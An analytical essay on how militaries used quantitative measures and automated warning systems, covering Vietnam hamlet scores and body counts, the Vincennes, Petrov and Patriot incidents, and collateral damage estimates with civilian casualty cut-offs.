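Pool and colleagues nevertheless took the danger seriously. They wanted efficiency reports, in which superiors assessed officers, to reward candour and accuracy over progress. They also recommended that advisers should not have to justify a changed grade to anyone. An adviser who changed a grade only because he had changed his mind would mark it with an asterisk, so that readers in Saigon would not think something new had happened in the hamlet.

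### The body count

Combat commanders faced similar pressure over a simpler figure, the number of enemy dead. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, Westmoreland's superiors gave him the goal of killing or disabling enemy soldiers as fast as the other side could field new ones. Counting bodies was an obvious way to track this, but it was a poor measure of who controlled the ground. After Operation Cedar Falls in January 1967, MACV reported 720 enemy killed in the Iron Triangle, but two weeks later a senior American officer found the area "literally crawling" with what looked like Viet Cong. Daddis warns against the common belief that the Army measured only body counts, and the hamlet grades support his view.

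The best-known evidence on inflated body counts comes from a survey by Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general turned political scientist who had served two tours in Vietnam. In 1974 he sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 army generals who had commanded there between 1965 and 1972, promising them anonymity. According to Jones (2026), 64% (about 111 men) completed it. Of these, 61% said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55% called the ratio of enemy to friendly dead a "misleading device to estimate progress".

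About 68 generals therefore said the counts were often inflated. The share among all 173 would be 39% if every general who did not reply had disagreed, and 75% if they had all agreed. The survey measured what generals believed after the war, so it cannot show how large the inflation was. *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013) quotes Kinnard as saying that the 61% had called the count "grossly exaggerated", which is stronger than the wording on his questionnaire.

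Some of the generals also offered a motive for false reporting. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes one who wrote that many commanders made false reports "to prevent their own relief" (to avoid losing their commands). Kinnard also told of a colonel who explained to a general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general replied that brigade commanders weren't, implying that they could be replaced. Junior officers in a 1970 army study reportedly described quotas and orders to recount until the number was high enough, according to a second-hand account in the encyclopedia article *Vietnam War body count controversy*.

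Not every commander gave in to pressure over body counts. General Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division, told an interviewer that he did not know his division's body count and "didn't care a hell of a lot", according to HistoryNet. A major general could presumably take this attitude more easily than a colonel whose general had just reminded him that many others could replace him.

An essay in War on the Rocks, however, defends the count as vital information in its proper context, since much of the American effort went into fighting large, organised units that no development programme would win over. On this view, Westmoreland's real mistake was to underestimate the enemy's willingness to accept losses and ability to control them by refusing battle. The Pentagon's systems analysts had pointed out in spring 1967 that the enemy could control his losses. This limited what even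 an honest count could prove, because a low count might mean that the enemy was beaten or that he was resting.

### A tool for managers or a measure of success

Robert Komer, who ran the American side of pacification from May 1967, said that the hamlet system was "designed for management, not just progress reporting", but acknowledged that the essentials of pacification were hard to quantify. At a news conference on the system in December 1967, he described pacification as mainly a process of converting people to the government's side, yet advisers had little room on the worksheet to report whether anyone had converted. Erwin Brigham, an officer who worked on the system, claimed only that it was reasonably reliable for "those key aspects of pacification that are measurable".

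A manager can work with fairly crude hamlet grades. If grades in one district fall for three months while those in neighbouring districts hold steady, someone should visit, even if the adviser grades generously. An official who tells the public how many South Vietnamese hamlets are secure needs the grades themselves to be accurate, as well as the trend. MACV used the system for both purposes. Between May and October 1967, MACV reported steady gains in the number of A hamlets before it was certain that the data were accurate.

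Later verdicts on the HES differ partly because the writers have different uses for it in mind. Daddis reports that three-quarters of Kinnard's generals thought the system had weaknesses but "was about as good as could be devised". *Are We Winning*, by CNA, an American research organisation that works for the military, calls it innovative but "highly unreliable" as a reflection of progress, and adds that by the end of the war officials had dismissed the whole effort as useless. Connable's RAND study *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), whose main cases are Vietnam and Afghanistan, blames centralised, quantitative assessment itself and proposes "contextual assessment" instead. By contrast, Bithorn's *The Haunting Rhymes of America's Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan* (2014) urged commanders in Afghanistan to adopt something like the HES, because their own figures dealt too much with the enemy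 and too little with everything else.

### The 1970 revision

In the 1967 system, more than 250 advisers gave hamlets letter grades. Their standards differed, and a superior could press any of them for a better grade. In the 1970 revision, a computer instead combined the answers to 169 questions on security, politics and the economy into one security score for each hamlet, from 1 (very insecure) to 5 (very secure). *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) confirms that the program used a Bayesian algorithm.

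A Bayesian calculation starts with a probability for each possible grade and adjusts it after every answer:

P(grade, given the answer) ∝ P(grade) × P(answer, given the grade)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and the results are scaled to add up to 1. The following example uses invented numbers and two answers: the hamlet chief sleeps in the hamlet, and the Viet Cong collected taxes there this month.

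| Score | Probability at the start | Chance that the chief sleeps there | Probability after the first answer | Chance of Viet Cong taxes | Probability after both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

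If the hamlet's score is the average of 1 to 5 weighted by these probabilities, it starts at 3.0, rises to 3.8 after the first answer and falls to 2.8 after the second. Someone at headquarters now has to make the judgement that an adviser used to make, by setting the columns of chances once for all the hamlets in the country.

This had advantages. Two advisers who reported the same facts would get the same score, even if one was stricter than the other. It is also harder to shade an answer about whether a tax collector came than a letter grade for "political activity", and an inspector can more easily catch a shaded answer. A colonel who wanted a better score would have had to ask an adviser to report something false, whereas before he could ask the adviser to reconsider a grade.

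The revision removed the adviser's ability to override the grade, though people still decided what to do with the grades. Suppose he knows that the tax collector in the example was a lone deserter who has since been caught. Under the old system he could leave the grade alone, but under a fixed formula he has to either accept a lower score that he thinks is wrong or give an untrue answer to a factual question. Anything he knows that the 169 questions don't cover has no effect on the score.

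### Bombing by rounded score

Air Force planners were among those who used the scores. When they allocated each week's preplanned air strikes, they considered hamlet security along with regional goals, enemy movements and the position and safety of friendly troops. Dell and Querubin explain, in a shorter account of their research, that the planners saw only scores rounded to whole numbers because the computer's limits kept it from saving or printing the full ones. A hamlet at 2.49 appeared as a 2 and one at 2.51 as a 3.

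Dell and Querubin used this accident of rounding to measure the effects of bombing. Hamlets just below and just above a cut-off had been alike before the computer scored them, but those just below were significantly more likely to be bombed afterwards. During a trial in 1969, when the computer calculated scores but nobody sent them to the planners, the cut-offs made no difference to the bombing. This is strong evidence that the printed scores changed where bombs fell. Rounding made a hamlet at 2.49 look a full grade apart from one at 2.51, so planners could treat the two differently without ever deciding that one was a more acceptable target.

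The strikes were counterproductive. Compared with no bombing, an average level of bombing raised the probability that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, against a sample average of 38%. It also raised the probability of a Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians by 9 points and lowered the probability that the local government collected taxes by 25 points. Opinion surveys and military records showed a similar pattern, so the result does not depend on the hamlet reports alone. Strictly, it applies to hamlets near a cut-off, where rounding could change the decision. Bombing may have had different effects in places that planners would have struck whatever the score.

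Security deteriorated after a strike, so the hamlet's score fell the next quarter, which raised the chance that aircraft would bomb it again. A planner who had only the printed grade could not tell whether a hamlet was slipping towards the Viet Cong by itself or because his own side had bombed it.

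## Vincennes, Petrov and Patriot: what followed when crews overruled or obeyed a system

An air defence crew may have a minute to decide whether to trust its screen, whereas an American adviser in Vietnam could argue over a hamlet's grade for months. The crew also usually learns within hours whether it was right. Such crews are operators rather than staffs, but three incidents between 1983 and 2003 are unusually well documented, and for two of them there is also some account of how superiors treated the people who made the decisions.

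### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin use the case in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) to show that algorithm aversion can kill. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. They cite an earlier CSET study, in which Kahn and colleagues also state that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian.

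The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) supports only half of this. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, could compare the ship's data tapes almost second by second with what the crew remembered. Much of the comparison concerns "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a radio exchange in which a ship interrogates an aircraft and the aircraft's transponder replies with a code. Only military aircraft reply in Mode II, while both civil and military aircraft use Mode III.

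| | Aegis recordings | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, as well as Mode III |
| Altitude around the time of firing | About 13,000 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Type of aircraft | None | F-14 fighter |

The last row weakens the claim that the crew rejected an identification made by Aegis. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that doing so was "still a matter for human judgment". An operator had labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" as it left the Iranian coast, and another later typed "F-14" beside it on the large screen. The Mode III code fitted an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one, because Iranian military aircraft also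 used Mode III.

The F-14 label began with the identification supervisor's separate IFF readout, which the crew trusted too much. It received replies only from a set area, which he had to move by hand. He left that area over Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft, for almost 90 seconds after the airliner took off. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, so Fogarty thought the Mode II reply might have come from a military aircraft on the ground. American intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept track of air contacts, interrogated the aircraft again and received only Mode III, but he remained convinced that it was a fighter.

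The charge that the crew disregarded correct output is much stronger for altitude. In the last minute or so, the same petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, eventually shouting, although his console would have shown a steady climb. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress unconsciously fits the data to what he already expects. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have confused altitude with range, which was falling. The officer who advised Captain Will Rogers on air threats had the true altitude on his own console but passed on the reports without looking at it. He explained that he "had no reason to doubt them".

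Rogers relied on his crew and did not himself overrule a machine. He was directing a gun battle with Iranian boats, did not normally read his own console, and used large screens that could not show altitude as it changed. Algorithm aversion therefore describes his decision poorly. It fits the rest of the crew only partly, since they accepted one misleading reading and ignored several good ones.

The equipment made both mistakes easier. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces military accidents, including Vincennes, to the way forces buy and develop software. Fogarty's recommendations give this explanation some support, because he asked the Navy to study making the IFF readout follow the selected aircraft automatically and to consider putting altitude on the large screens.

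### Whether the errors changed the decision

Fogarty wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on data from Aegis. General George Crist, who headed the command responsible for the Gulf, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe disagreed. He thought a contact without the F-14 label would have stayed "unidentified, assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way because it had left a military airfield during a battle, was heading straight for the ship and did not answer warnings.

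Crowe's argument explains why Rogers was suspicious, but not why he fired when he did. Rogers had told his superior that he would engage at 20 nautical miles, but held off at that distance because he had no electronic signal confirming a fighter. He was evidently still weighing evidence, so an accurate report that the aircraft was climbing could have affected his decision. One officer stood up and called out "possible COMAIR" (commercial air), and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Crewmen on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, took the aircraft for a civilian flight, and their captain judged it no threat to his own ship.

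The crew's past experience led them to expect a fighter, because American ships in the Gulf seldom had to deal with an airliner as a suspected threat. In the month before the incident, the ships challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, including 125 challenges to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Yet in one week that July, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single control centre in the region.

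### The Vincennes crew after the inquiry

Fogarty recommended no discipline for anyone. Crist made one exception and issued a letter of censure to the air warfare adviser for not making sure his information was accurate. The letter was "non-punitive", so it would stay out of the officer's record. Crowe recommended withdrawing it because he did not think the officer was culpable, and he argued that after so much publicity a private letter could no longer serve its purpose. The secretary of defense, Frank Carlucci, withdrew it.

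Rogers received the Legion of Merit, a high peacetime decoration, when he gave up command in May 1989. *Rogers Reassigned to Shore Duty* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reported that he then moved to a training group ashore, which Navy officials called a routine transfer. The Washington Post (1990) reported that Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, the ship's weapons and combat systems officer, had also received a medal, and that neither man's citation mentioned the airliner.

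The outcome was disastrous, but it clearly did not decide how the Navy treated these men. The reviewers asked whether Rogers had acted reasonably on what he believed at the time, which is a fair test of a decision made under pressure, but they applied it generously. The adviser could have checked the altitude with a glance, so his failure was one of judgement, yet even his private censure did not stand. The reviewers also accepted that Iran had forced the gun battle on the ship. But according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Vincennes was inside Iranian territorial waters when it opened fire on the boats, and the admiral who gave permission did not know this.

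### Petrov and the five missiles

Stanislav Petrov is the best-known example of an officer who overruled a warning system and was right. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported a missile launch from the United States. According to *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, Soviet forces were on alert for retaliation after the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

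Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer at the system's command centre near Moscow. Four more warnings followed the first, and he told his superiors that the alarm was false. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Petrov's reasons are known mainly from interviews he gave after the Cold War. He told David Hoffman of The Washington Post in 1999 that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and had faults, and the ground radars, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later than the satellites, did not confirm an attack. He also described "a funny feeling in my gut". In 2013 he told the BBC that he had never been certain the alarm was false and put the odds at about even. His decision therefore looks more like a choice of which error to risk than a confident diagnosis, and reporting a false alarm as a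 real attack might have helped to start a nuclear war.

Petrov said that his superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for failing to keep the log during the alarm, when he had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. He received no reward. He said this was because rewarding him would have meant punishing the influential people behind the faulty system. He left the army the following year and went to work for the institute that had developed the system, but denied that anyone had forced him out. He received honours decades later, mostly from foreign civilian groups.

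General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, made the incident public in the 1990s and said that the service had duly noted Petrov's correct actions. His statement corroborates the alarm and Petrov's correct judgement of it, but not what Petrov was thinking or his theory about why nobody rewarded him. Petrov's importance is also open to dispute. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no single officer could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a decision to launch needed confirmation from several systems.

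If Petrov's account is right, he got little credit for either the good outcome or his judgement. His superiors criticised his paperwork, which they could do without saying whether he had been right to disbelieve the satellites.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, after the system classified each aircraft as an incoming missile.

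The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. The computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the crew fired in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry. The Tornado's IFF was probably not working, and the battery lacked some of the codes and communications equipment that might have corrected the mistake. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered weapons from around the world and were far broader than the threat from Iraq required. In the inquiry's view, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

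The second was a US Navy F/A-18, which a Patriot battery shot down on 2 April, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system reported a ballistic missile. By Scharre's account, the Army had tried to prevent another accident by keeping launchers on standby, but the computer was still in automatic mode. When the false track appeared, the headquarters ordered the battery to bring its launchers to ready. Once they were ready, the computer fired without anyone ordering it to. If this is correct, the people involved did not realise that readying the launchers would cause the battery to fire.

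In both cases the soldiers were doing roughly what the Army had taught them. Kahn and colleagues report that official guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and that critics thought training relied on "rote drills" at the expense of judgement. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of air and missile defence, similarly argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the designers automated Patriot's functions without thinking enough about what this left its operators to do. He adds that people are bad at watching a machine for long periods and then stepping in at short notice. He thinks making crews more skilled would help more than simply keeping a person at the console.

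The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, blamed IFF failures, poor links between air defence systems, and a way of operating in which crews learned to trust the software. The board had seen IFF perform just as poorly in many training exercises and was "puzzled" that the problem "never garners enough resolve and support" for a lasting repair. The Army and the other services had kept flying and training with a known fault, usually without disaster, much as the shuttle engineers had grown more tolerant of damaged seals.

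The board considered the automatic procedure necessary for heavy missile attacks, in which a crew that paused over each target could respond too late. Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or casualties. But the board thought the procedure did not suit a war with few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control.

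Neither the board's public summary nor the British one proposes punishing or decorating any member of the Patriot crews. Both attribute the deaths to equipment, procedures and training, so they offer little evidence on whether the Army treated individual soldiers according to the outcome or their judgement. It is difficult to blame a crew that followed its training without also blaming whoever designed the training.

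### Why most alarms can be false

The board reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. It gave the ratio as 4,000 to 1, although these figures work out to about 4,600 to 1.

Suppose that Patriot detects all nine missiles and mistakes a friendly flight for a missile with probability *f*. The share of missile alarms that are false is then:

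41,000*f* / (41,000*f* + 9)

| Chance of mistaking a friendly flight for a missile | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 9 | 31% |

A system that classifies 99.9% of friendly flights correctly would therefore be wrong in about four out of five alarms. For most alarms to be real, it would have to misclassify fewer than one in about 4,600 friendly flights. An operator who hears that the system is "99.9% accurate" may reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that any alarm is almost certainly real.

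These error rates are invented because the board's public summary does not give the number of false alarms. Wrongful shootdowns were rarer than the alarms in the table. There were two in 41,000 flights, compared with nine correct engagements. Many flights never came near a Patriot battery, but several batteries could observe the same flight many times. The board estimated there might have been millions of such observations. With two million, an error rate of one in 100,000 would produce 20 false alarms.

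The ratio also combines alarms that were not equally likely to be false. All nine real threats were ballistic missiles. Iraq's air force did not fly during the invasion, so Iraq had almost nothing in the air that could launch an anti-radiation missile. The alarm that led to the Tornado being shot down was therefore much more likely to be false than a ballistic missile alarm, even if the computer was equally good at recognising both. A Patriot crew that knew only the system's overall record could not have known this.

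The same reasoning supports Petrov's decision. If a warning system produces one false alarm a year and the chance of a real attack in that year is 1%, the odds that an alarm is false are 100 to 1 before anyone looks at the details. If a real attack would begin with only a few missiles one time in 50, but half of all false alarms look like that, the odds for such an alarm rise to 2,500 to 1. The rarity of real attacks is not enough reason to dismiss an alarm, because an officer who relied on it alone would also dismiss a real attack. Petrov had a second reason, because this alarm did not look like the attack he expected.

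### What carries over to slower staff work

A planning staff usually has hours or days, so it can ask for another source or send a drone to look again. Such a check would have saved the Tornado, whose attackers had only a minute to decide and poor communications. But more time would not necessarily have saved the airliner. The officer who passed on the false altitude could have checked his console in a second, but he didn't because he trusted his colleagues. A planning staff can make the same mistake, even with hours to spare, if each section assumes that another has checked the estimate.

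Three other members of the Vincennes crew supported the report that the airliner was descending, but Crowe could not tell whether they had reached that belief independently. A headquarters staff can face a similar problem when one software estimate appears in an intelligence summary, a target folder and a briefing slide, because the commander may take it for three pieces of evidence.

Petrov's way of disagreeing is harder to transfer to staff work. He had a clear idea of what a real attack would look like, and within about 20 minutes he was proved right when no missiles arrived. An officer who doubts a computer's ranking of three courses of action has no comparably clear idea of the correct ranking, and the options that the commander rejects will never be tested.

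Operators and staffs also work from a default assumption, which determines who has to produce evidence. Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to connect the aircraft with the gun battle "until proved otherwise", and added that the proof never came. Under that rule, the crew could treat the aircraft as hostile unless someone proved in under four minutes that it was an airliner. The Navy kept a similar rule after the disaster. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 training manual's instruction to sailors for when time was short and the correct IFF reply did not come: "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

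## Collateral damage estimates and the civilian casualty cut-off

Unlike the nuclear planners in Omaha, American air staffs in later wars had a limit on deaths in the countries they targeted. Before a planned strike, they made a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians and civilian property near the target. From the early 2000s until 2018, a strike needed higher approval if the expected number of civilian casualties was above a set number, called the casualty cut-off value. "Casualties" strictly includes the wounded, though officers and journalists often describe the cut-off as a number of deaths.

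### Five levels of analysis

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the method for all American commands. An analyst first confirms that someone has positively identified the target. If no one has, the process stops. The analyst then takes a radius from a table of weapon effects, draws it around the target and looks for homes, schools and other civilian sites inside. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the work usually ends. Otherwise, the estimate is "high" and the analyst goes to the next level, which allows a more exact radius but places tighter restrictions on the attack.

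| Level | Basis of the analysis | Restriction on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One radius for almost any conventional weapon | None |
| 2 | Guided weapons in general | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular weapon and fuse | That weapon and fuse |
| 4 | The construction of nearby buildings | Usually a delayed fuse, so that the bomb bursts underground or inside the target |
| 5 | The expected number of casualties | Often a time of day, and sometimes higher approval |

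Each restriction reduces the danger to civilians but may increase the danger to aircrew or the chance that the strike fails. Commanders have to balance these risks, but the method produces a numerical estimate only for the risk to civilians.

People can still be in danger when the estimate is "low". At the first three levels, the radius ends where a person standing in the open would have a 10% chance of a serious wound. If 20 people stood just outside it, up to two could be seriously wounded on average. This is the worst case, because the danger falls with distance and the radii already allow for weapons that miss.

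Staffs often estimate collateral damage by computer. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq they used a program nicknamed "bugsplat", because the damage it predicted looked like a squashed insect on the screen. According to Human Rights Watch, the Air Force's model helped planners choose the weapon, fuse, angle of attack and time of day that would destroy the target with the fewest civilian casualties.

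### From floor area to casualties

At level 5, the analyst estimates casualties separately for every building or outdoor site that the weapon might affect, then adds them up:

casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The number of people comes from a population table, which gives typical densities for each kind of building by day, by night and during special events. Staffs can replace these densities with better information, for example from watching the building. The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25. For people indoors, it is 0.25 if their building lies entirely in the outer half of the radius.

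Suppose a bomb affects 3,600 square feet of an apartment block, and the table lists two people per 1,000 square feet by day and six by night (both invented figures). The method always rounds the result up.

| Position of the block | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Partly in the inner half of the radius | 8 | 22 |
| Only in the outer half | 2 | 6 |

With a cut-off of 10, only the night attack close to the block needs higher approval. Planners can avoid needing that approval by attacking in daylight or moving the aim point, and either change would probably spare people. But a block just inside the halfway line gets four times the estimate of one just outside it, although the real danger is almost the same. The rounded hamlet scores in Vietnam created similar artificial jumps.

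The result also depends on the accuracy of the population table. If the block held three times as many people by day as the table lists, a daytime strike close to it would be expected to harm 22 people, but the worksheet would still show eight and the local commander could approve the strike.

### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs warn that the method does not account for weapon malfunctions, passers-by nobody could predict, or secondary explosions, such as those in an arms store. It also assumes that the staff has identified the target correctly, although the Joint Chiefs note that most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentified targets. The analyst confirms that an identification exists, but the casualty estimate does not include the probability that it is wrong.

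A strike in west Mosul on 17 March 2017 went wrong in two of the ways the method does not account for. An American bomb hit a building with two Islamic State snipers on the second floor. According to the Pentagon's account in Defense Daily, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know that so many people were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known.

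### From 30 to zero to ten

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, traces the cut-off to an argument with a lawyer. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, an armed Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house in Kandahar. Gersten told Defense Daily that the general in charge wanted to fire, but a lawyer at U.S. Central Command objected that the four people around Omar were civilians. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards but could not prove it, and Omar drove away. Some months later the command held a conference to agree on cut-offs in advance. Under a cut-off of six, a commander could then go ahead with a strike when four people were present.

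For the invasion of Iraq, Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, reportedly had to approve any target with an estimate of more than 30 civilian casualties, according to Human Rights Watch. Marc Garlasco, then a Pentagon intelligence analyst, gave a slightly lower cut-off in an interview quoted in Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing*. He said that killing up to 29 people in a strike on Saddam Hussein was "not a problem", but that 30 required approval from Rumsfeld or President Bush.

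Rumsfeld personally approved more than 50 strikes expected to kill large numbers of civilians, according to a New York Times report that Senator John Kerry later cited in a question to the Pentagon. Common Dreams' *How Many Civilian Deaths Are Acceptable* (2009) reproduces the question with a threshold of 50 deaths, which is probably a mistake, since Human Rights Watch, Garlasco and Defense Daily all give 30. With either number, the approvals show that strikes above the cut-off could still go ahead.

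According to Salon's *When is an accidental civilian death not an accident?* (2007), the "magic number" of 30 had been dropped by 2007 and the approval process was secret, but the expected number of civilian deaths still determined who had to approve a strike. In Afghanistan the cut-off was in effect zero. *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation*, by the law professor Gregory McNeal, cites officials who said that the president or the secretary of defense had to approve any planned strike by the NATO-led force that was expected to harm even one civilian.

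The campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria also began with a strict limit. The military's report on a strike at Hatra, in Iraq, listed the limit as "NCV = 0", according to BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*. In April 2016, defence officials told reporters about looser rules. Commanders could now accept up to 10 civilian casualties in several areas, depending on the time, the place and the value of the target, while the riskiest missions went to the White House, according to Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016). Defense Daily dates the change to the end of 2016, but officials had already described the looser rules in April.

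### Whether the cut-off became a norm

The cut-off was meant to work as a risk norm, because a strike below it needed no special justification. The official labels reinforced this because they depended on the cut-off. A strike with an estimate of eight civilian casualties was labelled "high" when the cut-off was zero and "low" when it was ten. The Joint Chiefs call the cut-off the "primary decision aid" at this level.

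Whatever the cut-off, the law forbids a commander to attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A strike expected to kill two people can therefore be illegal if the gain is trivial, even though one expected to kill 40 can be legal. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* says this judgement depends on what the attacker knew or should have known beforehand, not on how many people actually died. Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, argues that critics are wrong to call the cut-off itself a war crime, because the International Criminal Court's founding treaty requires a guilty state of mind.

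Politics as well as law affected the cut-offs. According to the 2017 Los Angeles Times essay *Civilian casualties are not inevitable. They are a choice*, the cut-off for Afghanistan was zero because civilian deaths damaged relations with the Afghan government, while the Pentagon accepted more in Iraq and Syria because it considered Islamic State a greater threat. A greater threat can justify more risk to civilians. Relations with Kabul, however, have little to do with the military value of a particular target, so the cut-off partly reflected how many civilian deaths Washington could accept politically. Other governments can set different cut-offs, as Israel did in Gaza after October 2023.

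It is less certain that a higher cut-off made officers accept deaths they would otherwise have refused. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, told Defense Daily that there was "strong evidence" that lower cut-offs led to better outcomes for civilians. However, The Cipher Brief's *After Israel’s Retaliation Against Iran, What Comes Next?* reports that a partly declassified military review found temporary rises in civilian casualties between 2015 and 2017. The military concluded that letting lower-level commanders approve strikes was not a major cause. It was judging its own rules, but the fighting also moved into crowded cities in those years, which would have raised the toll under any cut-off.

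A better test would be whether estimates cluster at the cut-off. If staffs treated 10 as acceptable, there should be far more strikes with estimates of 9 or 10 than of 11 or 12. Such a cluster could have a good cause, if planners chose smaller bombs to stay within the cut-off, or a bad one, if they understated the estimates. Researchers could tell which only by comparing the estimates with the number of people actually harmed.

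The cut-off also applied to each strike separately. With a cut-off of 10, a local commander could approve 20 strikes with an estimate of five casualties each, for a total of 100 estimated casualties, without asking anyone more senior.

### Due care and the defence of the method

John Emery, a scholar of the ethics of war, objects to the belief that better technology makes Western warfare more ethical. In *Probabilities towards death*, he judges bugsplat and later targeting algorithms by the principle of due care. In the philosopher Michael Walzer's version of this principle, soldiers must not intend civilian deaths, and must also try to reduce them, accepting some extra risk to themselves to do so. A casualty estimate can help them reduce deaths by showing which weapon or time of attack would harm fewer people. But it doesn't show how much more danger a commander's own troops should face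 to bring an estimate down from eight to two. A cut-off of 10 gives the commander no reason to consider this, because both estimates are below it.

In *Accountability for Killing* (2013), the political scientist Neta Crawford argues that many civilian deaths that armies call accidents are foreseeable results of their rules and procedures, so the organisation bears responsibility as well as the individual soldier. The cut-off supports her case, because a staff that writes an estimate of 22 civilian casualties on a worksheet has foreseen them. Crawford also wrote for WBUR (2016) that strikes almost always carry some risk to civilians, when the United States acknowledged only 15 civilian deaths in its campaign against Islamic State.

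McNeal argues that such critics overlook what staffs do. In *Guest Post*, written for the website Lawfare, he described a "major disconnect" between commentators' descriptions and the rigorous steps the military followed. By his figures, fewer than 1% of planned operations that followed the method caused collateral damage. Of the cases that did occur, 70% came from failed identification, 22% from weapon malfunctions and 8% from a deliberate decision that the military gain was worth the harm. If all these figures describe the same operations, fewer than one in 1,250 caused civilian harm that commanders had knowingly accepted.

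Garlasco gives this some independent support, because he had become a critic of American air strikes by then. After research in Afghanistan for Human Rights Watch, he said in PBS's *U.S. Considers Ways to Prevent Civilian Deaths While Battling Afghan Insurgency* that the Air Force had basically removed civilian casualties as a problem in planned strikes. He said the problem was strikes called in by troops under fire, who have little time for a full estimate. Sewall, in a study for the Air Force, also argues that better technology did not make the fall in civilian harm inevitable. CNA's *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2024) finds that American forces reduced civilian harm while staying effective, but not consistently.

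The defence is convincing for planned strikes in Afghanistan, but those took place under a cut-off of almost zero, so they cannot show how officers behaved when the cut-off was 30. Staff can also estimate civilian casualties carefully and still strike the wrong target. In McNeal's figures, 92% of the incidents came from misidentification and malfunctions, which the casualty estimate leaves out. A post on the blog of CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study technology, criticises the earlier stage of identification, where analysts turn suspicion about a person into a probability.

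### Estimates against recorded deaths

The physical part of the method has a reasonable basis, since the weapon tables draw on tests, combat observations and computer models. The Pentagon has much less evidence on the number of people harmed. Garlasco told Defense Daily that in more than 20 years he had not seen the Pentagon reconcile its predictions of civilian casualties with the actual numbers. He also said that planners in 2003 had relied on old census figures, and that ground investigations in Afghanistan stopped in 2015.

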